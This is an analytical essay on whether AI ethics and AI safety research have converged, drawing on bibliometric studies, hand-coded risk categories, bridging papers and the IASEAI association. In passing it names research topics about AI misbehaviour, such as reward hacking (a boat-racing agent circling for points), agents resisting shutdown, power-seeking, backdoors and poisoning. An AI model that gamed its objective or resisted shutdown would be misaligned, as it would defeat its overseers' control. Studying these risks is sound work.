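Their most interesting finding on the near-term and long-term question was a ninth cluster, which they put in an appendix because it contained little technical work. Its 1,268 papers dealt with superintelligence, AI risk and the future of AI in general. Its most-cited works included Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Baum's example of research useful to both sides. *Concrete Problems* is a technical agenda, but by 2021 it appeared on the map among books about the distant future, apart from the large clusters of technical work.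 Some of the divide between near-term and long-term concerns may therefore have been within AI safety itself.

The map gives only a hint about whether ethics and safety researchers write papers together, because it doesn't measure co-authorship. Its software puts each paper in one cluster, but papers in different clusters can still cite one another, and Toner and Acharya didn't report how strongly the ninth cluster was tied to the other eight. They also defined AI safety as technical research and didn't look for clusters on fairness or discrimination, so the map can't show how far ethics was from safety. CSET rebuilt the map in August 2021, and only rough equivalents of the original clusters remain.

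CSET's *who cares about trust*, a later study using the same data, found that papers using the terms "safety", "reliability" and "robustness" were scattered widely across the clusters of AI research. This makes it even harder to treat "safety" as the name of one community. Many people who use these words may not think of themselves as AI safety researchers, which is a problem for any study that identifies its two sides by keyword.

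## Whether the two literatures study the same problems

The scarcity of joint papers doesn't show that ethics and safety researchers have different interests. Two groups can work on the same problem for years without writing a paper together if they come from different disciplines, depend on different funders, submit to different conferences or use different names for the problem. Roytburg and Miller themselves write that institutional silos "obstruct significant thematic overlaps".

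Overlap in subject matter is also closer to what the bridging authors claimed. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh said that near-term and long-term issues were connected, and Baum looked for work that would serve both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tested a version of this claim on 3,555 papers. They found seven kinds of risk that both fields study, and weaker evidence that safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers.

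### Words, embeddings and hand coding

The simplest way to compare two literatures is to count words. If "recourse" appears 40 times per million words in ethics abstracts and twice per million in safety abstracts, it is a distinctive ethics word. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a version of this ratio that gives less weight to rare words, whose frequencies can differ by chance. But word counts miss a shared subject when the two sides use different terms for it, and they suggest a shared subject where there isn't one when the sides use the same term differently. *A multidomain relational framework to guide institutional AI research and adoption* (2023) gives "fairness" and "discrimination" as examples of terms that machine-learning researchers and ethics scholars understand differently.

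Embedding similarity deals with the first problem. A language model turns each abstract into a list of several hundred numbers, which we can picture as an arrow. Abstracts with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions, even if they share few words. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The score doesn't show why two texts are similar. It could be because of the research problem, the type of AI system or the prose style.

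In hand coding, a person reads each abstract and assigns it categories from a list. This is slow and depends on the reader's judgement, but the categories at least have definite meanings. If someone labels an ethics paper "data distribution shifts", others can read the abstract and disagree.

### The two sets of papers

The ethics set consists of 942 papers from FAccT and 833 from AIES, going back to the first meetings in 2018. It therefore includes the work on value alignment that AIES invited from the start.

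Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to make more choices to build the safety set. They started with the papers from their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), and added papers from 35 labs and individual researchers. The labs include Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, but also the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where three of the bridging authors worked. Some of the 1,780 "safety" papers are therefore about policy and society, and would fit in at AIES.

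The earlier review covered 383 papers, and its database search closed on 1 November 2023. Even if all 383 went into the new set, nearly four-fifths of that set came from the added labs and researchers, probably including almost everything from 2024 and 2025. This affects any trend over time, because the later papers come from different sources than many of the earlier ones.

### What each side writes about

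The words that distinguish the two sets are mostly what someone familiar with the dispute would expect. Words about racial disparity, injustice, recourse and facial recognition appear almost only in the ethics set, as do the remedy terms "participatory" and "intersectional". The safety set's distinctive terms include "catastrophic", backdoor attacks and out-of-distribution errors (mistakes on inputs unlike the training data). Its distinctive remedies include machine unlearning and monitoring a model's written reasoning.

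To code the papers by hand, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed 60 specific ethics risks in six groups and 56 specific safety risks in eight groups. They also listed 79 ethics remedies and 70 safety remedies. One of the two researchers then assigned each paper up to three categories.

On the ethics list, "bias in automated decision-making" was assigned far more often than any other risk, 843 times compared with 319 for the runner-up, a lack of suitable ways to measure fairness. On the safety list, the most common risk was "suboptimal modeling choices", assigned 282 times. The risks that made AI safety famous were assigned less often: 120 times for instrumental goals (an AI system seeking power or resources as a means to something else), 37 for systems that improve themselves, and 34 for agents that resist being shut down.

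*AI Safety for Everyone* had found the same emphasis on ordinary engineering. The largest group of papers it reviewed dealt with noisy data and outliers, and the smallest included papers about existential risk. Its search terms included "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", which would have favoured this result. However, it kept only papers that gave a need for safe AI as part of their motivation.

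Much AI safety research is therefore near-term, because it concerns systems that already exist, but that doesn't make it AI ethics. Someone can write a paper about making a classifier tolerate mislabelled data without asking who suffers when it fails. Baum could easily find work here that serves both time periods, but it would mostly provide common ground between two groups of engineers.

### Seven shared risks

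To find the overlap, the annotator coded every paper twice, once with its own field's list of categories and once with both lists combined. In the second round, papers from each field often received the other field's categories. From these overlaps, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identified seven risks that both fields study.

| Shared risk | What ethics papers tend to ask | What safety papers tend to ask |
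|---|---|---|
| Systems nobody can interpret | Do the people affected get an explanation they can use? | What is happening inside the model, and can developers monitor and control it? |
| Wrongly specified systems | Where do people and the system misunderstand each other, and what biases appear in use? | Do developers understand what the system should do and how it works? |
| Unreliable benchmarks | Do the tests capture fairness? | Do the tests capture weak performance, misuse and dangerous capabilities? |
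| Inadequate governance | Who is liable when something goes wrong? | Does the system stay reliable throughout its life? |
| Opaque training data | Where did the data come from, and is any of it abusive or under copyright? | How do the data affect what the model can do and what it memorises? |
| Data that change after training | Does a fair system become unfair? | Does performance get worse? |
| Malicious use | How should a system treat immoral commands? | How do attackers get round a model's safeguards or poison its data? |

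Researchers in the two literatures can ask very different questions about interpretability. If a bank's model refuses someone a loan, an ethics researcher would typically ask what the bank owes the applicant. One popular answer is a counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have got the loan with £4,000 less debt", which gives the applicant something to act on or dispute.

A safety researcher would be more likely to study the model's internal workings. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks the model's internal activity into parts that people can try to name, and circuit analysis traces how those parts affect one another. The researcher is usually worried that a model will behave well in testing and differently later, so the work has little to do with the applicant. Even a perfect circuit diagram wouldn't help someone who needs a loan, and the sentence about £4,000 could be true without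 helping anyone predict how the model would behave in unfamiliar circumstances.

Each researcher could still use the other's work. If the applicant suspects that the model has inferred their ethnicity from their postcode, inspecting its internal activity might help to find out, but the inspection has to be valid. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a safety paper by Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that a tool meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true might only be detecting words like "not". They set it beside an ethics paper by Eriksson and colleagues, who also object to claiming too much for a test and complain that many benchmarks never define what they measure.

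Some papers already span both literatures. In 2025, AIES published Ayonrinde and Jaburi's philosophical account of what counts as an explanation in the kind of interpretability research that safety labs do.

Whether interpretability counts as a shared problem depends on how ethics and safety are defined. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences. They counted research on interpreting highly capable systems as safety, but put explanations of narrow or deployed models in a separate class with robustness. Under those definitions, the loan example belongs to neither ethics nor safety, and much of the overlap is ruled out before any papers are counted.

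The coding has an obvious weakness, because one person did it from titles and abstracts, using categories that person had helped to write. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh randomised the order of the papers and shuffled the list of categories each time, but they didn't compare the labels with anyone else's. The two lists also contain near-duplicates. An ethics paper about bad benchmarks could be labelled "unreliability of AI benchmarks" from the ethics list or "benchmark inflation" from the safety list, and the second label would make the paper appear to cross between fields. Since the seven risks are broad and the examples convincing, a second coder would probably find most of the same risks, but might get quite different numbers.

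### Shared topics without contact

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured whether papers discuss the other field. They had GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, read the full texts and give each paper two scores from 1 to 4. "Engagement" is how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, and "integration" is how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Working on a topic that belongs to the other field did not by itself raise a paper's engagement score. The model's scores agreed fairly well with a human check of 272 papers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration.

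They used the scores to place each paper in one of four modes. "Disengagement", meaning low scores on both, accounted for 95.4% of the papers. The other 163 papers divide as follows, with the split between fields calculated from the published percentages.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 24 | 48 |
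| Critical bridging | High | High | 21 | 38 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 26 | 6 |

The category names are a little misleading. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but a paper about one hiring tool may leave out AI safety because it isn't relevant. "Compartmentalized" is an odd name for papers that score high on bringing the fields' concerns together.

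Ethics researchers wrote 26 of the 32 confrontational papers, which fits Häggström's impression that most calls for the other side to step back came from them. But they also wrote nearly as many bridging papers as confrontational ones.

When the annotator could choose categories from both lists, 17% of those given to disengaged ethics papers came from the safety list, and 28% of those given to disengaged safety papers came from the ethics list. Both figures are inflated by near-duplicate categories, but they still suggest that people who don't discuss each other's field do a fair amount of work on the same problems.

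Papers that discuss the other field are mostly about values and governance, and tend not to address the technical problems the two fields share. Between 36% and 41% of them, depending on the mode, raise risks such as opaque automated decisions, compared with 27% of disengaged papers. But only 3% to 10% offer methods for making systems more transparent, compared with 19% of disengaged papers. These differences could be chance, since they weren't statistically significant once Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh corrected for the number of comparisons. If they are real, the two sides have engaged little with each other's work on interpretability, a problem they share.

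That would be a missed opportunity, because solving a problem that one field studies can cause a problem that the other studies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a paper by Weidinger and colleagues reporting that methods for reducing toxic speech have made language models biased against marginalised groups. A researcher who measured only toxicity would miss this bias and consider such a method successful.

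### Did safety papers move towards ethics?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh calculated the average embedding similarity between ethics and safety papers from the same year and found that it rose over time. This suggests that the fields are getting closer, which a shared list of problems can't show because the overlap could be decades old.

To see which field had moved, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared each year's papers with the other field's average over all years. They report that safety moved towards ethics and not the other way round. To illustrate, suppose the arrows for ethics papers always point due east, while those for safety papers point 80 degrees away from east in 2018 and 60 degrees away in 2025. The similarity between the fields rises from 0.17 to 0.50. Safety papers get closer to the ethics average, but ethics papers stay the same distance from the safety average because they haven't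 moved.

They show the rise on a chart, but in discussing it they don't state its size or report a test of whether it could be due to chance. They have also become more cautious about it. It was one of the main results in the March 2026 version, but by October they had moved it to a supplement, among exploratory figures they considered too coarse for detailed conclusions.

The most serious rival explanation is that both fields turned to language models. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found that the number of papers on large language models at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025. Across all the conferences the study covered, large language models became the most common topic in 2024, overtaking reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing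 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, describe language models as driving changes of topic across computer science. An ethics paper on stereotypes in chatbots and a safety paper on tricking chatbots will both mention prompts, outputs and users, even if their authors have entirely different aims.

This explanation would predict a larger change in safety abstracts than in ethics abstracts, which had always been about people. Much of the older work in *AI Safety for Everyone* concerned agents learning in simulated environments or classifiers' robustness to noise, and its abstracts often use words like "constraints" and "convergence". Once safety researchers began studying systems that talk to people, their abstracts would sound more like ethics abstracts, whatever the researchers' aims. This probably accounts for a good part of the rise.

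The safety literature also gained many new contributors. In Silva and Oduro's data, safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 (about 35 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,290) and overtook ethics. The few people working on safety in 2020 can't have written most of the 2025 papers, so the average could have moved because newcomers had other interests. The change of sources in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's safety set could have had a similar effect.

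Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making scientific prose more uniform. This can explain only the most recent part of the rise, since few researchers used such tools before late 2022. The tools would also tend to pull both fields towards the same style, which fits poorly with a change in only one field. The use of a single coder does not affect this result, because software did the embedding.

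The effect of leaving out blog posts is harder to assess. Posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum probably resemble FAccT papers less than safety conference papers do, so including them would widen the gap in every year. Including them would change the trend only if safety researchers had moved from posts to papers. That may have happened as the field grew, in which case some of the convergence would come from researchers learning to write for reviewers.

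### What "ethics" was when safety approached it

The average for the ethics literature combines different kinds of work. Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, studied the conference's papers from 2018 to 2021 by hand, with topic modelling (software that groups words often found together) and through a network of citations. Topics related to fairness and machine learning dominated all others. They concluded that quantitative work on fairness had displaced discussion of AI policy and governance, though accountability became more common over the period. Three of the five researchers had long been involved in FAccT research, and they began the study convinced that the conference needed more variety.

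*The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane et al., 2022) examined how FAccT and AIES papers dealt with harm to marginalised groups. FAccT papers regularly named particular groups that AI systems had harmed, while most papers at the first AIES were much more abstract. Across both conferences, most papers either didn't address such harms or only implied them.

So a safety paper can come closer to the ethics average by resembling a technical paper on fairness metrics, even if it doesn't address injustice. Many ethics researchers would want to see safety papers address injustice before they called this convergence.

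Silva and Oduro looked for that interest more directly. In their classification, 78% of ethics papers mention direct harm to society, but only 11% of safety papers do. Much of this gap comes from their definitions, because they gave each paper only one main class and defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups. The figures also pool all six years, so they don't show whether safety papers became more concerned with society over time.

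Silva and Oduro's figures on race are harder to attribute to how papers were classified. A safety paper could have mentioned race in a sentence and kept its classification, but only 8 of 2,182 do. Of the 254 papers in the whole collection that focus on race, 3 describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Silva and Oduro had said in advance that finding such language would count against their argument that AI safety excludes racial harm. The two literatures have hardly begun to study discrimination, the most heavily studied subject in AI ethics, as a shared problem, even if the wording of their abstracts is now more similar.

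## Whether the papers changed research practice

Ethics and safety researchers share some problems, write few papers together and describe their work in increasingly similar terms. None of this shows what part the bridging papers played. Research practice covers the questions researchers choose, the people they work with, the venues they use and the terms in which they describe their work. To claim that the papers changed it, someone would have to show three things:

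- The researchers whom the bridging authors wanted to reach came across the papers.
- Some of those researchers then worked differently.
- They would not have made the same change anyway.

### What would count as evidence

Citations, reading lists and forum posts can show that people came across the papers. This evidence is decent for the AI safety community but thin for the AI ethics community, where the Montreal AI Ethics Institute is the main early example. A short survey asking FAccT authors whether they had heard of any of the five papers would be more useful than another citation count.

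To tell whether a paper changed someone's work, we need to compare what they did before and after reading it. If a researcher who had spent years auditing hiring software read Prunkl and Whittlestone and then began to study how such software might affect inequality over fifty years, that would be good evidence of a change. If the researcher had already been studying this, adding a citation would show only that they agreed with the paper.

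The hardest part is showing that research practice wouldn't have changed anyway. Comparing people who cite a bridging paper with people who don't would be misleading, because those who cite one were probably already interested in both fields. Better evidence would be a researcher's own account of why they started a project, or a change that began soon after a paper came out and before anything else could explain it. Distinctive wording is also more useful than a common phrase like "common ground", because someone who writes about "incompletely theorized agreements" on AI policy has probably read Stix and Maas.

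Each paper's requests can be turned into something observable, though other causes could produce the same result.

| Paper | What we would expect to see | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Baum (2018) | Technical work whose authors say it will help with both existing and advanced systems | Existing systems become advanced enough to raise both kinds of concern |
| Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh | Ethics papers that use forecasting; safety papers that study present policy | AI changes so fast that everyone has to look ahead |
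| Prunkl and Whittlestone | Authors drop or define the time labels, and separate capabilities from impacts | Forecasts of advanced AI get shorter, so the labels stop making sense |
| Baum (2020) | Studies of systems between today's and human-level AI | Companies start to build such systems |
| Stix and Maas | Policy proposals that both communities support for different reasons | A bill or a summit forces both to respond |

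### A FAccT paper that fits almost every row

In June 2023, 22 researchers, many of them at Cambridge or in Montreal, presented a FAccT paper that matches most of this table. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) discusses systems that can do more with less human direction. It treats agency as a matter of degree and names four characteristics that increase it: people give the system a goal without specifying how to reach it, the system acts on the world without a human stepping in, it behaves as if it were pursuing a measurable objective, and it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period. For example, someone reviewing the literature with a search engine has to enter the queries and read the papers, while a more agentic system would need only the topic.

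These systems belong to Baum's medium term. Chan and colleagues expected continued scaling to produce systems noticeably more agentic than those of 2023, but did not predict human-level AI. They also distinguished capabilities from impacts. One of their examples of a delayed harm was a single rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. They suggested that ethics researchers could borrow from scenario planning and forecasting, as Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh had already proposed.

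"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" drew its list of harms from both the safety and ethics literatures. The safety literature supplied reward hacking, illustrated by a program that was meant to win a boat race in a video game but drove in circles collecting points. The ethics literature supplied the worry that a "coding elite" of developers, executives, investors and professors would gain still more power. One of the paper's policy ideas was to ban systems above some threshold of agency from sectors such as health care and criminal justice. An ethics researcher could support this because failures in those sectors harm marginalised groups most, and a safety researcher because it would keep systems that are hard to control away from important decisions. This fits what Stix and Maas call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same policy for different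 reasons.

Chan and colleagues also responded to an objection many ethics researchers raise, that talk of AI "agency" lets companies avoid blame. They replied that people can be responsible for what their agents do, as when a court holds an employer liable for negligent hiring. They shared the critics' concern about hidden labour and mystification, but thought it was a reason to study agency carefully rather than call it a myth.

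Yet they cited none of the five bridging papers. They justified the subject to FAccT readers by pointing out that ethics researchers had themselves stressed the need to anticipate harms. They also cited research on the long-term fairness of algorithmic decisions dating back to 2016, before Baum's first paper. An ethics researcher could therefore have reached this subject through the fairness literature alone.

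### Influence through colleagues

Chan and colleagues may have known about the bridging argument even though they didn't cite the papers that made it. One of them worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where ÓhÉigeartaigh and Maas had worked, and another had funding through Cave's centre. Shahar Avin, who wrote the 2020 Cambridge essay with Whittlestone, commented on the project. Three of the 22 had written a report with Stix, Prunkl and ÓhÉigeartaigh in April 2020 on how AI developers could make claims about their systems that outsiders can verify. Chan and colleagues cite that report twice, once on restricting deployment and once on tracking the use of computing power.

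The report had 59 authors, so any two of them may never have spoken. But with this many connections, it would be surprising if nobody in the group had come across the bridging argument. Emma Bluemke was also one of the 59. Bristow and colleagues modeled their chart on her 2023 chart of separate questions about AI risk, which resembles Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions. The resemblance may be a coincidence, but Bluemke and Prunkl had at least worked on the same document.

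Personal influence is easier to see in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, which Sam Clarke and Whittlestone presented at AIES in August 2022. Two years earlier, Prunkl and Whittlestone had warned that researchers who confused capabilities with impacts might neglect the long-term effects of current systems. The survey covered those effects. Clarke and Whittlestone defined a long-term impact as one that many future generations would feel, and suggested a hundred years as a rough starting point, which follows the 2020 advice to say what "long-term" means.

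None of the survey's 80 references is a bridging paper. The acknowledgements thank Maas, ÓhÉigeartaigh, Avin and Michael Aird for comments. Aird is almost certainly the MichaelA who had doubted on the Effective Altruism Forum that unfair algorithms could have very long-lasting effects. The survey describes one way AI could have such lasting effects. A company with more data, computing power and talent builds better products, gains market share and so acquires more of all three. If the people who lose out also have less access to the benefits of AI, the inequality could become very hard to reverse.

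Whittlestone's part in the survey doesn't show a change, since she already held this view in 2020. Clarke's may. In 2021 he co-wrote an Alignment Forum post that distinguished scenarios in which AI takes over, and a year later he was writing about discrimination and income inequality as well as loss of control. That looks like the kind of change the bridging authors wanted, and working with one of them is a more plausible cause than reading a six-page paper. But one post is weak evidence of his earlier interests, and he may have cared about these issues all along.

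The survey also contains evidence that the 2020 warning had little effect elsewhere. Clarke and Whittlestone found many ways in which AI might concentrate power but little analysis of the long-term consequences, and they had particular trouble finding work on how AI could reduce inequality in a lasting way. Researchers had had only two years to respond, but Prunkl and Whittlestone had asked them to pay attention to an existing gap rather than to start a new field.

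Several of the bridging authors later moved into policy work. Whittlestone joined the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank; Stix joined Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation; and Maas joined the Institute for Law & AI. They could have used the argument in advice to governments and companies, which would produce few academic citations. But these employers mostly deal with risks from advanced AI, so their colleagues were not the ethics researchers whom the papers had reached least. A good test would look at whom all seven authors hired, supervised and advised, and what those people had worked on before.

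### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

Both fields now share a professional association, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). According to CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation affiliated with it, the association began after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, as cooperation on AI governance lost momentum. Stuart Russell chaired a steering committee from May 2024, the association incorporated as a nonprofit that November, and it now has more than 2,000 members.

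IASEAI's stated mission is to ensure that AI systems "are guaranteed to operate safely and ethically". The statement doesn't mention near-term and long-term concerns or any bridging paper. In the announcement of its first conference, reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, the association invited specialists from many kinds of organisation to discuss recent work in "AI safety and ethics". Organisations rarely cite papers in such texts, so the lack of citations is only weak evidence against their influence. The wording treats safety and ethics as one subject, as the bridging argument does, but the phrase is too common to trace to a source.

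People from the ethics side did take part. ICT4Peace, a foundation that attended the first conference in Paris in February 2025, lists Kate Crawford among the speakers, alongside Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Crawford had called worry about superintelligence a distraction in her 2016 newspaper article. The association council's community committee includes Margaret Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, all known for work on present harms. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has also become an affiliate.

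Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025), a report from an attendee, describes the conference as mainly a gathering of people "already committed to AI safety". The writer was contrasting them with people who oppose regulation, not with ethics researchers, so the remark does not contradict the point above. It suggests that the association brought together people who already wanted stricter rules for AI, whichever harms worried them most.

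The bridging papers were probably not needed for any of this. The call for papers for the first AIES listed both fairness and value alignment before Baum's 2018 article was in print. The Future of Life Institute was one of that conference's sponsors, so a funder was already willing to pay for joint meetings before most of the bridging papers existed. The institute has also supported the new association. Its notice *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), published five days before the Paris conference, reports a $1.85 million grant, and a second notice (2026) reports another $1.95 million.

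The association may still change how researchers work, whatever led to its founding. Its second conference has peer-reviewed proceedings from AAAI Press, with a DOI for each paper. Safety researchers had lacked this kind of venue, and Roytburg and Miller published their study of the divide there.

### What else was changing

Language models, the open letters of 2023, new government institutes and new funding could also have brought the fields together, even if no one had read Baum or Stix and Maas. Their dates help narrow down what each could have caused.

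Language models came early enough to matter for Chan and colleagues, whose first draft dates from February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft relies on a series of systems that could search the web, write code or operate a computer. By 2022, researchers from Anthropic and DeepMind were already presenting work on language models at FAccT. Researchers from both fields have reason to study a product that can generate insults against a minority group and also help someone write malware.

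Comparing papers by topic could help separate the effect of language models from that of the bridging papers. If language models brought the fields together, the change should be concentrated in papers about language models. If the bridging argument did, the change should also appear in work on facial recognition, credit scoring or autonomous weapons. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's labelled papers would allow a rough version of this test.

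The open letters came too late to explain either test-case paper. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and in May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Clarke and Whittlestone had presented their survey in summer 2022, and Chan and colleagues had posted their draft in February 2023. The letters may well have affected later work, including the founding of the association, by making governments want advice on advanced AI.

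The government institutes came later still. The United Kingdom set up the first in November 2023, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) launched in San Francisco a year later with ten members, including Kenya and the European Commission. The members describe themselves as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. They can give researchers from both fields jobs and a shared task, such as testing a model before release, but they can't have caused anything that happened before late 2023.

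Funding was available throughout. Chan and colleagues acknowledge support for individual authors from Open Philanthropy, the Effective Ventures Foundation and Longview Philanthropy, three funders connected to effective altruism. A grant does far more than encouragement from a position paper to help a doctoral student pursue an unusual topic for years. But the grants don't explain why the group chose to write for FAccT, since funders of this kind mostly paid for work that went to machine-learning conferences or online forums.

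A shared method can also bring together people who work on fairness and people who work on alignment. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, is useful for both because anyone who wants an AI system to follow human values has to decide whose values count and what to do when they conflict. The workshop series SC4AI, which started in 2023, will hold a meeting called "Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety" in Montréal in February 2027.

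The association has many likely causes besides the bridging papers. Clarke and Whittlestone's survey has far fewer, because it predates ChatGPT, the letters and the institutes, but Whittlestone had also co-written a bridging paper.

### The quarrel from 2021 to 2023

The quarrel grew louder after 2021, which may suggest that the papers were not very persuasive. That year Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked on existential risk, accused much of their field of relying too heavily on technological solutions. Chan and colleagues cite this criticism as one they had to avoid. The March 2023 letter cited a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four replied within days that the letter concentrated on hypothetical future risks and ignored harms that companies were already causing. That June a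 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday, four years after a journal from the same publisher had printed Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's call for cooperation.

Roytburg and Miller describe 2023 differently, citing "broad support" for the proposed moratorium as evidence that both communities are critical of unconstrained AI development. They also mention the founding of the Distributed AI Research Institute and Safe Superintelligence. The reply from Bender and her colleagues casts doubt on the first example, and the other two hardly suggest cooperation. Both founders had left large AI companies, but Gebru founded the institute to study AI's effects on marginalised communities, while Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence to build a safe superintelligence.

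Still, the hostility is weaker evidence against influence than it looks. The papers didn't end the quarrel, which none of their authors had promised, but we can't tell from the hostility how bitter it would have been without them. A few well-known people can also dominate a public argument while others work together. FAccT accepted Chan and colleagues' paper in the same year that the letter and the editorial appeared, and Mitchell, who co-wrote the reply to the letter, later joined the association's council.

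### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Much of the hostility came from what Roytburg and Miller call the "distraction argument", that focusing on improbable catastrophes takes talent, funding and attention away from people AI is already harming. The largest direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them.

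The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. The experiments were large, and Hoes and Gilardi had committed to an analysis in advance, so this is good evidence against the idea that worrying more about one risk makes ordinary readers worry less about others.

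A survey respondent can be very worried about bias and extinction at the same time, but researchers have to divide limited time and grant money between the two problems. Someone who spends three years on a thesis about deceptive AI can't spend the same three years auditing welfare software. Reading a few headlines is also different from working for a decade in a field where colleagues, employers and funders all care more about one kind of risk.

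Testing the distraction argument on researchers would require following grants and careers. For example, a study could check whether universities that received large gifts for AI safety then hired fewer people to work on fairness than similar universities did, or whether doctoral students moved from one subject to the other. Hoes and Gilardi make the argument less plausible for public attention, which matters because politicians respond to voters, but their work does not bear on the complaint about talent and funding.

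### AlgorithmWatch's case against cooperation

In September 2025 AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates the social effects of automated decisions, published a careful version of the ethics side's objections in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) state that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously and that future people matter. They accept that accountability work and long-term safety research could in theory inform each other, and they are open to using forecasting methods.

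They object to how longtermists multiply the probability of an outcome by its value. If the outcome affects an almost unlimited number of future people, even a 1% chance of preventing extinction outweighs anything that affects only people alive now. Loi and colleagues conclude that the two perspectives are "structurally at odds", because "one framework is designed to override the other". Someone who believes that human rights should not be traded for expected benefits can't compromise with a framework in which they always can be.

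If this is right, neither better vocabulary nor a search for shared topics will help much. An incompletely theorized agreement might still work for a while, but it would be fragile if one side were ready to abandon it as soon as the calculation changed.

The objection doesn't apply to everyone who works on AI safety. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone alive today can multiply that by eight billion people and get 80 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. That probability is still disputed, and Loi and colleagues criticise such estimates for relying on personal judgements instead of observed frequencies. But the disagreement is then about evidence, and weighing rights against extinction no longer involves an almost infinite number of future people.

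They also distrust the funding. They put Open Philanthropy's spending on alignment-focused AI safety research at $336 million, and complain that the Future of Life Institute and similar groups have too much influence on policy. Readers who share this view would see the grants behind Chan and colleagues' paper and the new association as a reason for suspicion, even if the recipients sincerely cared about present harms.

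Loi and colleagues still write about "near-term and long-term perspectives", yet one of their arguments would fit in a bridging paper. They describe how human rights violations could weaken democracies, leading to a failure of coordination and then an inability to deal with existential threats. They suspect that longtermists neglect this path because it is hard to model, but concede that this suspicion needs empirical testing. Such a study would have to trace how harms from existing systems could affect the distant future, which is the kind of question Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted more people to ask.
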